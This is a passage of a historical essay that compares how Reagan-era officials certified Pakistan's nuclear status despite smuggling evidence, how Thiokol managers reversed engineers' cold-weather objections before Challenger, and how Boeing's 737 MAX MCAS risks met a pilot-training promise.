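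### The Pervez arrest and the argument in Washington

In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian businessman. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan* reported that he had tried to buy 25 tons of a special steel used in enrichment plants. He had also tried to buy beryllium, a metal used in the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction, and to bribe a customs official for an export licence. One of his notebooks contained the phrase "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant".

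The arrest came about ten weeks before the Symington waiver expired, while a new aid programme was before Congress. Adelman wanted Reagan to apply the Solarz amendment and cut off aid. Reagan could then offer to waive the penalty if Pakistan stopped its smuggling and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5 per cent. Adelman's staff had checked the facts against the law's main tests and thought the case met them, but Adelman feared that State Department lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the amendment.

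Before giving a view, the State Department's lawyers wanted to see the documents Canadian police had seized and hear the undercover tapes. They also asked whether a presidential finding might prejudice the trial. These were reasonable concerns, but the department's talking points for Congress show that officials were also "particularly concerned about weakening the President's hand in discussions with the Soviets on Afghanistan". They argued that Moscow would have less reason to settle if it came to doubt that Washington could work with Pakistan.

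The department also described the same evidence differently to different audiences. In its talking points of about 26 July, where certainty might have led to Pakistan losing its aid, it treated the steel's purpose as something nobody should assume before reviewing the evidence. In a cable drafted two days later to help foreign governments tighten their export controls, it described the steel as "probably intended" for Pakistan's centrifuges.

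In November Adelman asked Reagan to delay the Pressler certification, to keep up the pressure on Pakistan while it waited for its aid. He did not claim that Pakistan already had a bomb. George Shultz, the secretary of state, who made the formal recommendation on certification, advised Reagan to certify at once.

Congress briefly held up the aid by letting the Symington waiver lapse, which stopped new commitments. It then granted another waiver for 30 months instead of the six years Reagan had wanted. MERIP attributes Congress's acquiescence that winter to the delicate stage of the Afghan negotiations, not to any belief that Pakistan had scaled back its nuclear programme.

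### A finding followed by a waiver

A jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts on 17 December 1987, the day Reagan signed the Pressler certificate. The bribery charges failed, possibly because Pervez's lawyers had argued entrapment. He later won a new trial, did not contest one charge over the beryllium, and left prison in 1990. On 29 December 1987, Morton Abramowitz, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that the smuggling network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

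Reagan accepted the finding. In the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 88-5 of January 15, 1988* (1988), he determined that the goods were for use "in the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device". He waived the penalty by certifying in the same document that withholding aid would seriously prejudice American efforts against nuclear proliferation and jeopardise the common defence.

Within 29 days, Reagan had certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and determined that it was buying materials to make one. The two statements are consistent, since a country can be making something it does not yet have. The Solarz amendment let Reagan admit the fact and continue the aid anyway. The Pressler amendment had no such waiver, so anyone who wanted the aid to continue had to find that Pakistan did not possess a device. A threshold without an override looks stricter, but it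 gives people who want to continue a reason to press for a favourable finding instead of a waiver.

Representative James Leach, who favoured a partial cut in aid, complained at a hearing in July 1987 that the Solarz amendment left the administration so little choice that a waiver on security grounds was "virtually inevitable". The administration did waive the penalty. A smaller one might have been less likely to be overridden.

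### What it meant to possess a device

According to the historian in Dawn, State Department lawyers wrote a paper on the meaning of "possess". They had no precedent because earlier laws had used words such as "manufacture" and "acquire". They interpreted the word to mean that a country possessed a device if it had an assembled one, or if it had all the components but stored them in different places. A country did not possess a device if it lacked any essential part, whether because it could not make the part or had decided not to.

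The lawyers' reading was not the department's official view, and it was stricter than critics sometimes suggest. Pakistan could not have passed the test merely by leaving the last step of a bomb's assembly unfinished. A 1986 press report, preserved by The Black Vault, put Pakistan only "two screwdriver turns" from a fully assembled bomb. If that was literally true, the lawyers' reading would have ruled out certification.

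The legal reading was generous because a country could have the design, the trigger, the uranium and the machine tools and still not possess a device, provided it had not yet shaped the uranium into a core. The lawyers warned of "grey areas" that depended on when a government chose to stop. Pakistan could therefore come within a few weeks' work of a bomb, and the president could still sign the certificate.

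Congress had narrowed the threshold before the certifications began, by deleting "developing" and "acquiring", so the certifications were mostly not a reinterpretation. The administration could not change the law's wording afterwards, whereas AI companies can change the thresholds in their own policies. A neutral reader could defend the lawyers' reading of "possess", but that reading made certification depend heavily on whether Pakistan had made one component, in a secret programme that American intelligence saw only in part.

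Officials also had reason not to learn more. According to the Wilson Center, they feared that certification would become impossible if Pakistan told them the truth about its programme. Zia had promised to do nothing to embarrass Reagan. In the spring of 1987 Richard Murphy, an assistant secretary of state, warned that Zia was close to a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". Murphy was worried at that point about a public scandal, which could have come well before a finished bomb.

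### The official defence

Officials defended the aid as a way to discourage Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. They argued that Pakistan wanted the bomb because it feared India, and would have less need of one if it had modern aircraft and an American ally. All five certification letters to Congress included a version of this argument. In March 1987 Murphy told a Senate subcommittee that threats and public ultimatums would reduce American influence, and that undermining the relationship would push Pakistan towards nuclear weapons.

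If they were right, the usual rule for holding does not apply. That rule, p × L > D + C, assumes that stopping removes the danger, and cutting off aid would not have dismantled Kahuta. Let p be the probability that Pakistan gets a usable weapon with American aid, and q the probability that it does so without. Cutting off aid is then worthwhile only when

(p − q) × L > D + C.

Officials believed that q was at least as high as p. If so, the left side is zero or negative, and no evidence from Kahuta, however alarming, could justify ending the aid. The second half of Pressler's certificate required the president to make the same kind of judgement, that aid would reduce the risk, and this was very difficult to disprove.

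Some evidence supported the belief. Pakistan had continued work at Kahuta after Carter suspended aid, and by the spring of 1979 his administration had concluded that its efforts against the spread of nuclear technology in South Asia had "reached a dead end". But Pressler points out that Pakistan made its greatest nuclear advances when American aid was at its height. Adelman also wanted to use the threat of a cut-off to bring p down, and in 1986 he thought it possible that Zia would give up enrichment to keep the aid. Reagan never made that threat in earnest, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

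Pakistan did not test a weapon while the aid lasted, which defenders could claim as their one success. But it also did not test one in the nearly eight years after the aid stopped. Its first tests came in May 1998, a few weeks after India's, which suggests that relations with India mattered more than American money.

### Richard Barlow

Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst, won commendations for his part in the investigation that caught Pervez. On 22 July 1987 he and General David Einsel, the national intelligence officer for nuclear proliferation, briefed a House subcommittee in secret. Einsel gave several answers about Pakistan that Barlow thought were false, and Barlow contradicted him in front of the members.

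The Senate later asked a federal court to look into Barlow's treatment, and Bruggink heard the case. At trial the government did not defend the accuracy of Einsel's testimony, which written answers had since corrected. Charles Burke, one of Barlow's supervisors, did not think the error was an accident.

Barlow's immediate superior then took him off Pakistan. Barlow saw this as punishment. Burke said that he and the superior were frustrated that their office's views on Pakistan had no effect, and had decided that the work was a waste of Barlow's time. Bruggink believed Burke. Burke's explanation is still hardly reassuring, because it means that a good analyst stopped working on the subject after his managers concluded that nobody would act on the results.

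Barlow joined the Pentagon in January 1989. That summer the administration wanted to sell Pakistan more F-16s. Mother Jones' *Political Intelligence* values the deal at $1.4 billion. On 2 August Arthur Hughes, a Pentagon official, testified to Congress in favour of the sale. According to his prepared testimony, the aircraft could not deliver nuclear weapons unless the United States released much more technical data. Barlow told his superiors that the testimony was untrue. On 4 August he received notice of dismissal, and within days the Pentagon suspended his security clearances. He resigned from the post on the day the dismissal was due to take effect.

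Bruggink concluded that Barlow had suffered no injustice, although the timing of the dismissal looks damning. Barlow's supervisor, Gerald Brubaker, had written in April that he could release Barlow within the year, and had been discussing the dismissal since late July, before Hughes testified. Colleagues found Barlow hectoring, and Brubaker complained that he neglected every country except Pakistan. Brubaker also feared that Barlow would give secret information to congressional staff, because Barlow believed that the CIA had misled them at another briefing in July.

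Inspectors general at the CIA and the State Department disagreed, finding that officials had punished Barlow unfairly, according to Newsweek Pakistan. Bruggink could not question Brubaker, who had died, or read the transcript of the July briefing, which remained secret.

The dates make it unlikely that Barlow lost his job because of the F-16 testimony, but his wider campaign over Pakistan probably contributed. Brubaker listed Barlow's plan to speak to the House staff among his reasons in a private memorandum, but left it out of the letter he gave Barlow. Like Brian Urquhart in 1944, Barlow had pressed an unwelcome finding and had also given his superiors ordinary reasons to want him gone, and it is hard to separate those reasons from their reaction to the finding.

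Barlow has also alleged, and repeated in The Tribune (2025), that State Department officials tipped off Pakistan before the Pervez arrest. Inam ul-Haq, the retired brigadier working with Pervez, did slip out of the United States at the last minute. Papers from the National Security Archive lend the allegation some support. Armacost told Zia in August 1987 that the Americans had alerted his government, through letters and the ambassador, to an issue it needed to address urgently. It is still unknown whether those alerts revealed the operation.

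### October 1990

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Bush certified that October but did not certify again when the new fiscal year began on 1 October 1990. The Heritage Foundation's *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto* put American aid for the previous year at $621 million, which gives an idea of the sums at stake.

The most visible loss was 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered and the United States could no longer deliver. By Pressler's figures, Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them, and American military credits had covered the other 11. Five years later Pakistan had received neither the aircraft nor a refund. But millions of dollars of aid already in the pipeline went through, and American firms could still sell Pakistan some military equipment.

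After the cut-off, the US official Reginald Bartholomew went to Islamabad to discuss how aid might resume. A British record of the talks, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), lists three conditions. Pakistan claimed to have met two, one of which was to stop producing highly enriched uranium. It refused to meet the third, which was to destroy its nuclear cores and other bomb components, saying domestic politics made this impossible. Bartholomew replied that the US president could not sign a Pressler certificate while Pakistan had the cores.

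Pressler credits the sanctions with halting enrichment, which $5 billion in aid had failed to do. That is fair, but Pakistan probably already had enough material for several weapons when it stopped, so it gave up much less than it would have by stopping in 1986.

### Stronger evidence or a cheaper decision

Bush may have refused to certify because there was better evidence that Pakistan had crossed the threshold, or because the Soviet withdrawal had made Pakistan less useful and a break with it less damaging.

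Bartholomew's position on the cores favours the first explanation. It matches the lawyers' reading of "possess", under which a country with every essential part has a device even if it keeps the parts separate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in 1991 that Pakistan had machined six warheads in July 1990. If he meant cores and was right about the date, Pakistan acquired the missing part between the fifth certification and the date for the sixth, and so crossed a threshold whose meaning had not changed.

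Bush's certification in October 1989, eight months after the Soviet army left Afghanistan, is also evidence that the war was not the only reason the certifications continued. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet-backed government in Kabul was still fighting the resistance and Washington still wanted Pakistan's help against that government. A break with Pakistan would have harmed American interests less than in 1987, but it would still have harmed them.

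Others thought that Pakistan had crossed the line much earlier. According to Mother Jones, a senior Pakistani official admitted in 1992 that the country had been able to assemble a weapon by 1987. Pressler cites a 1987 German memorandum in which a British official was "convinced" that Pakistan already had a few small weapons. Neither proves that cores existed at the time, since being able to assemble a weapon is not the same as having one, and the British official may have been wrong. But they show that a less committed reader of the intelligence could have refused to certify three years before Bush did.

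In December 1987 Norman Wulf, who was running the arms control agency after Adelman's departure, warned that without real nuclear restraint the relationship was unlikely to survive "in a post-Afghanistan environment". The historian in Dawn writes that before Congress passed the Pressler amendment, American officials promised Pakistan the certifications for the duration of the aid package and warned it of what would follow. If they made that promise, they had decided to certify before seeing the evidence. She does not name her source, so the claim deserves some caution.

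The two explanations are compatible, and probably both are needed. Even on a generous reading of "possess", news of the cores would have been hard to reconcile with certifying that Pakistan did not possess a device. By 1990 the administration also had much less reason to look for a more generous reading. It is impossible to know whether Reagan would have refused to certify on the same evidence in 1987, when the Afghan talks were at a critical stage. His waiver of the Solarz penalty a few weeks later suggests that he would at least have looked for another way to continue the aid.

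## The space shuttle Challenger, January 1986: the engineers' objection on the night before launch

Like the Pressler amendment on American aid to Pakistan, NASA's launch reviews put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead. Each contractor had to certify that its part of the space shuttle was ready to fly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the firm that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. By midnight their managers had recommended the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, after hot gas leaked through one of the joints that had worried the engineers.

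Most of the evidence about the evening before the launch comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). The witnesses agree on most of the sequence of events, but they all testified knowing how the flight had ended, so their memories of tone and motive deserve some caution.

### How the joint sealed, and what cold did to it

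Each booster had four steel segments full of solid fuel, which workers stacked at the launch site. Engineers called the joints between these segments field joints, and each shuttle had six. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment slotted into a groove in the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster and sealed the gap, and putty on the inside shielded them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring into the gap before any hot gas could get past. The second ring was a backup.

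In 1977 Thiokol discovered that pressure bent the joint open, although its designers had expected it to close. The gap finished widening about 0.6 seconds after ignition, so the rubber O-rings that sealed it had to follow the metal very quickly. Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then drew the plates apart at roughly the speed of the joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The results gave a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold, but they could not establish the temperature at which a joint would leak, because the plates did not reproduce the gas pressure that helps to seat a ring in a real motor.

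### Damage that NASA came to accept

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the booster contract, and some of its own engineers objected to the joint from the start. One of them, Leon Ray, reported in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the seal as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Three months later, NASA headquarters waived its rule requiring a backup. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol nevertheless kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly.

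The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of one of them. When damage recurred in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA accepted that margin of about 5 per cent and kept flying.

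In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a cold spell with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the hardware, found the grease between the rings as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the gas leak more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". According to the Rogers Commission, an 18-page analysis had been cut to a single chart by the time it reached headquarters, and the chart did not mention temperature.

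Another flight that April did worse damage, in a joint near the nozzle. The first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion. This was nearly twice the calculated maximum, which assumed that the ring would seal before the gas began to erode it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, responded with a launch constraint, which formally required him to resolve or explain the problem before each flight, but he then waived it six times in a row.

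Boisjoly wrote to his vice-president in July 1985 that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seal, but the team struggled to get help from the rest of the company, and one manager began his October report with "HELP!" At a briefing in August, Thiokol and Marshall had told headquarters that the work should go faster and that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

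Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people less worried about the next flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. Experiments on near misses have since found a similar tendency. Laboratory tests did support some of the new limits, but NASA and Thiokol usually set those limits after a flight had exceeded the old ones. The tests also concerned rings that had lost material, not rings that were too cold to move.

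### The teleconference of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9.38 the next morning. A Marshall manager then asked Thiokol whether the cold forecast was a concern, and the company's engineers in Utah met to discuss it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, obtained the forecast temperatures, about 22°F at dawn and 26°F at launch time. He told his colleagues in Utah that the engineers, not the programme managers, should make this decision.

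During a first call at 5.45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Marshall manager Judson Lovingood took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

The main call began at 8.45 p.m., linking Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that a cold ring would take longer to seal and might let gas through when the second ring could no longer seal the joint. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, since that was the coldest they had been on any previous flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme,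 supported his engineers.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that nothing in the charts changed the existing case for flying. At some point that evening he objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He later testified that only people in Florida recalled hearing this objection, so he did not believe it had gone out over the phone line.

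Thiokol was asking for a delay until the weather warmed up, but Mulloy's remark shows that he saw the request as a permanent restriction on winter flights. He was exaggerating. Thiokol's 53°F minimum would not have stopped any earlier flight, because none had been colder than that, though few had flown in midwinter.

His technical objection was stronger. The 53°F limit was the lowest temperature in Thiokol's flight experience, and no one knew that the joint would fail below it. Thiokol had fired a motor on the ground at 40°F without damage, and a pressurised ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test rig instead of a joint. Even McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure, but he could not understand how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature approved for the motor.

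Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol the authority to hold the launch, which could go ahead only if Thiokol changed its advice. At about 10.30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion took half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, opened it by calling for a management decision. Boisjoly went over the evidence again with photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson did so with a sketch of the joint. They stopped when they saw they were not convincing the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

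They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. The actual margin was about 2.4 times the worst erosion on any field joint, which occurred in 1981. Neither point answered Boisjoly's objection, because a ring that moves too slowly may never seal, however much rubber is left, and the delay could last until the second ring had also stopped working.

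Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing against the launch, adding that there would be ice on the pad and that heavy seas were driving back the ships sent to recover the boosters. The NASA managers told him it was not his concern.

When Mulloy and Reinartz rang Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, around 11.30, they discussed the ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought his level of management had resolved the argument. Jesse Moore, the top official in the launch chain, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, also testified that nobody had told them of Thiokol's objections. Challenger took off at 11.38 the next morning. The air temperature was 36°F, and the Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed was at 28°F, give or take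 five degrees.

### Where the burden of proof moved

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly also described this reversal. Lund had no new test results when he changed his advice. In effect, he had been asked to prove that the joint would fail, and he agreed to the launch because he could not.

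The change was easy to miss because NASA's questions were familiar. Marshall's managers routinely looked for weaknesses in contractors' data, and Hardy testified that the discussion was no different from many others. Hard questioning protects the crew when a contractor says it is ready to launch, but it puts them at risk when the contractor asks to wait, because every gap in the data then counts in favour of launching.

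A similar dispute arose the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because it did not know where the ice would go. John Peller, its vice-president of engineering, thought serious damage unlikely but said he could not prove the launch safe, adding, "And normally that's what we were asked to do." NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich decided to proceed. The ice played no part in the accident, but the commission again concluded that NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

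### Seven flights or twenty-three

Seven earlier flights had come back with damage to the O-rings in their field joints. On a graph of those flights alone, the damage looks no more common in cold weather than in warm. The points form a shallow U, with two damaged joints at 53°F, one each at 57, 58 and 63°F, one on each of two flights at 70°F, and two at 75°F. In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley write that data in this form played an important part in the teleconference. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the paper's introduction for students.

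The graph is flawed because it leaves out the flights on which nothing went wrong. The table adds them, using Simonoff's (1999) flight-by-flight figures.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

Every flight below 65°F had damage, against 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is

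C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855,

or about 1 in 250. This overstates the evidence a little, because anyone choosing 65°F as the dividing line has already seen where the damage falls.

Another possible cause was the higher air pressure NASA used from February 1984 to test the field joints for leaks, which blew holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. All four cold flights came after that change, but so did eleven warm ones, and only two of those had field-joint damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones is C(6,4) / C(15,4), or about 1 in 90. The effect of cold therefore remains when only flights after the change are compared, though there were very few of them.

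Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for not using a more convincing graph. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* examines this charge. It is a harsh one, because the engineers had an afternoon to prepare and Boisjoly later said that he did not have all the temperatures. The failure lay more in the previous year, when Thiokol and NASA both knew that cold might matter but neither checked the flight record for its effect. NASA also distrusted statistical analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

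### The risk at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the chance of an event. If p is the chance of damage to one of a flight's six main field-joint rings and T is the temperature, then

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bT.

Montana State University refitted their data and obtained a = 5.20 and b = −0.118. With these values, the chance of damage to each ring is about 4 per cent at 70°F, 26 per cent at 53°F and 82 per cent at 31°F, the launch temperature used in the paper. The model therefore predicts damage to about five of the six rings on Challenger's flight.

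A scorched O-ring can still seal, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also accounted for the further steps that lead to a fatal leak. They estimated that the probability of catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have lowered their estimate to about 2 per cent.

These numbers depend on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, although the data span only 28 degrees. The published error on b gives a rough 95 per cent range of about 20 to 99 per cent for the probability of damage to each ring at 31°F. The flight record also cannot confirm that the curve keeps its shape in such cold. A BYU-Idaho course exercise with a simpler version of the model gets a 99.96 per cent probability of O-ring damage at 31°F, which is far more precise than 23 flights can justify. Ground firings at 40, 45 and 49°F had produced no damage, which is evidence against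 a steep curve. It is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because in at least some of these firings workers had smoothed the putty by hand, which they could not do on a stacked booster.

The uncertainty does not justify the decision to launch. Even 20 per cent per ring is more than four times the estimate for a mild day. On the central figures, waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. By the rule (p − q) × L > D + C, waiting was therefore worthwhile unless the delay cost more than a ninth of the value of the shuttle and seven lives. Nobody had these estimates that evening, but all the flight data behind them already existed.

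The estimated 13 per cent chance of disaster also shows how unreasonable it was to ask for proof of failure. If the six joints were equally reliable and independent, each had a 97.7 per cent chance of holding. Boisjoly was in effect looking for proof that a seal would fail when it would probably work. Feynman pointed out to him at the hearings that five of Challenger's six joints had not failed, so a proof that all six would fail would have been wrong.

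Tests after the accident closely supported the engineers' temperature limit. The joint that leaked had an average gap of about 0.004 inches, so tight that the ring filled its groove and gas could not easily get behind it. In a test rig with the same gap, rings did not seal at 25°F, sealed unreliably at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently without letting gas past only at 55°F. With a wider gap, they mostly sealed even at 25°F. These results showed that cold was dangerous in combination with a tight joint, though the investigators could not rule out that the putty or frozen rainwater had also contributed to the failure.

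### Pressure and silence, or an ordinary decision

The Rogers Commission blamed the launch on flawed communication and pressure. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Thiokol's original booster contract was worth an estimated $800 million. The company had reason to fear losing the work, and Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might turn to a competitor. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". It also thought Aldrich and Moore would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

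The evidence for pressure is mostly testimony, and the witnesses disagree. Boisjoly felt it strongly, and Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before, but Mason said they made little difference to him. The evidence that information failed to reach senior officials is much stronger, since nobody disputes the call to Aldrich about the ships. What they would have done with the information is less certain. Thomas and Marshall's director, William Lucas, both testified that they would have objected, but they said so after seven people had died. Headquarters had received a detailed history of O-ring damage in August and kept flying, and Aldrich heard Rockwell's doubts about the ice in person and went ahead.

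Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule (Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses its conclusions). She used NASA's and Thiokol's records, transcripts of the investigators' interviews, and her own interviews. She argued that the waivers that shocked the commission were routine steps in a procedure for flying with known risks. In her account, engineers and managers had examined the damage year after year, found a technical reason to accept it and recorded their decision. On the night before launch they followed the same customs, which gave more weight to measurements than to an engineer's judgement.

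Much of the testimony fits her account. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. McDonald had signed a letter in December asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the new seal was unfinished. Hardy followed custom in refusing to overrule the contractor, and no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the commission found that Marshall had not done so. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had replaced power with culture in her explanation. Thiokol's engineers had tolerated the same damage for years but still wanted to stop the launch. Their managers, talking to their largest critic and customer, reversed that advice in half an hour. A shared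 habit of accepting damage does not explain why Lund changed his answer from no to yes between nine and eleven o'clock.

Her explanation is much stronger for the years before. Pressure on a single evening does not explain why NASA accepted erosion in 1981 or kept citing a backup ring that it had officially stopped relying on. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work later in 1986, also put the main blame on years of poor technical decisions, not on poor communication. A direct line from the engineers to Moore might have saved the crew if the main problem was that he never heard the objection. But if he shared the belief that O-ring damage was tolerable, he might have heard the same argument and launched anyway. NASA changed its reporting lines after Challenger, but it again came to treat repeated damage as routine, and it lost Columbia in 2003.

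## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2012 to 2019: test results that threatened a promise about pilot training

While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX airliner, its engineers and test pilots found signs of danger in an automatic system called MCAS. There is no record that the most serious test result reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, and the two managers running the programme said it never reached them. In the Challenger case, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers put their objection to NASA the night before the launch. The MAX entered service in May 2017. One crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two aircraft.

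Most of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on Boeing's emails and on interviews with its managers. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The documents it quotes are better evidence than its commentary, which can rely on hindsight, as when it calls one engineer's question "remarkably prophetic".

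### A promise the FAA had not approved

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus, the A320neo, and sold the MAX as an aircraft that pilots of the previous 737 could fly after a short course on a computer. The FAA grades this training from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, which requires no simulator.

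In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, its first American customer for the MAX. Boeing would pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably "due to any reason". It would also cover training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required a longer course or a simulator. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so these per-aircraft payments alone could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

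Boeing also made the promise publicly. A July 2014 press release stated without qualification that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA ruled on the question. Few MAX simulators existed, so a simulator requirement would also have delayed airlines in putting the aircraft into service. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned in February 2015 that training above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers.

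Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, told the committee that they knew little about the Southwest contract. The promise still affected their work. Teal described Level B as a "design objective", and in 2013 managers rejected an extra check on the aircraft's measured speed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

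### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position on the wing, which changed how it handled close to a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to compensate. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle rose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

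Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides from flight to flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. It could do so again after the pilots corrected it, and keep doing so until they used two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser. Such sensors were known to fail, and the committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

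In its first version, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a version that worked at low speed too and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed. Teal later said he approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

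Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| How pilots stopped it | Pulled back on the stick | Followed the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

How Boeing rated the danger of a failure explains the single sensor better than the training promise does, since the aircraft already had a second sensor and Boeing's later redesign used both. The rating depended on how quickly Boeing expected pilots to react.

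### The simulator session of 2012

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation of MCAS as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would recognise and deal with that fault within about four seconds.

An engineer's email of 1 November 2012 describes how two Boeing test pilots responded to such a failure in a simulator. One, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in the FAA's terms means a failure likely to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The engineer asked the pilots whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots react quickly enough to justify a rating of "hazardous", or whether some would be too slow, which would make the rating "catastrophic".

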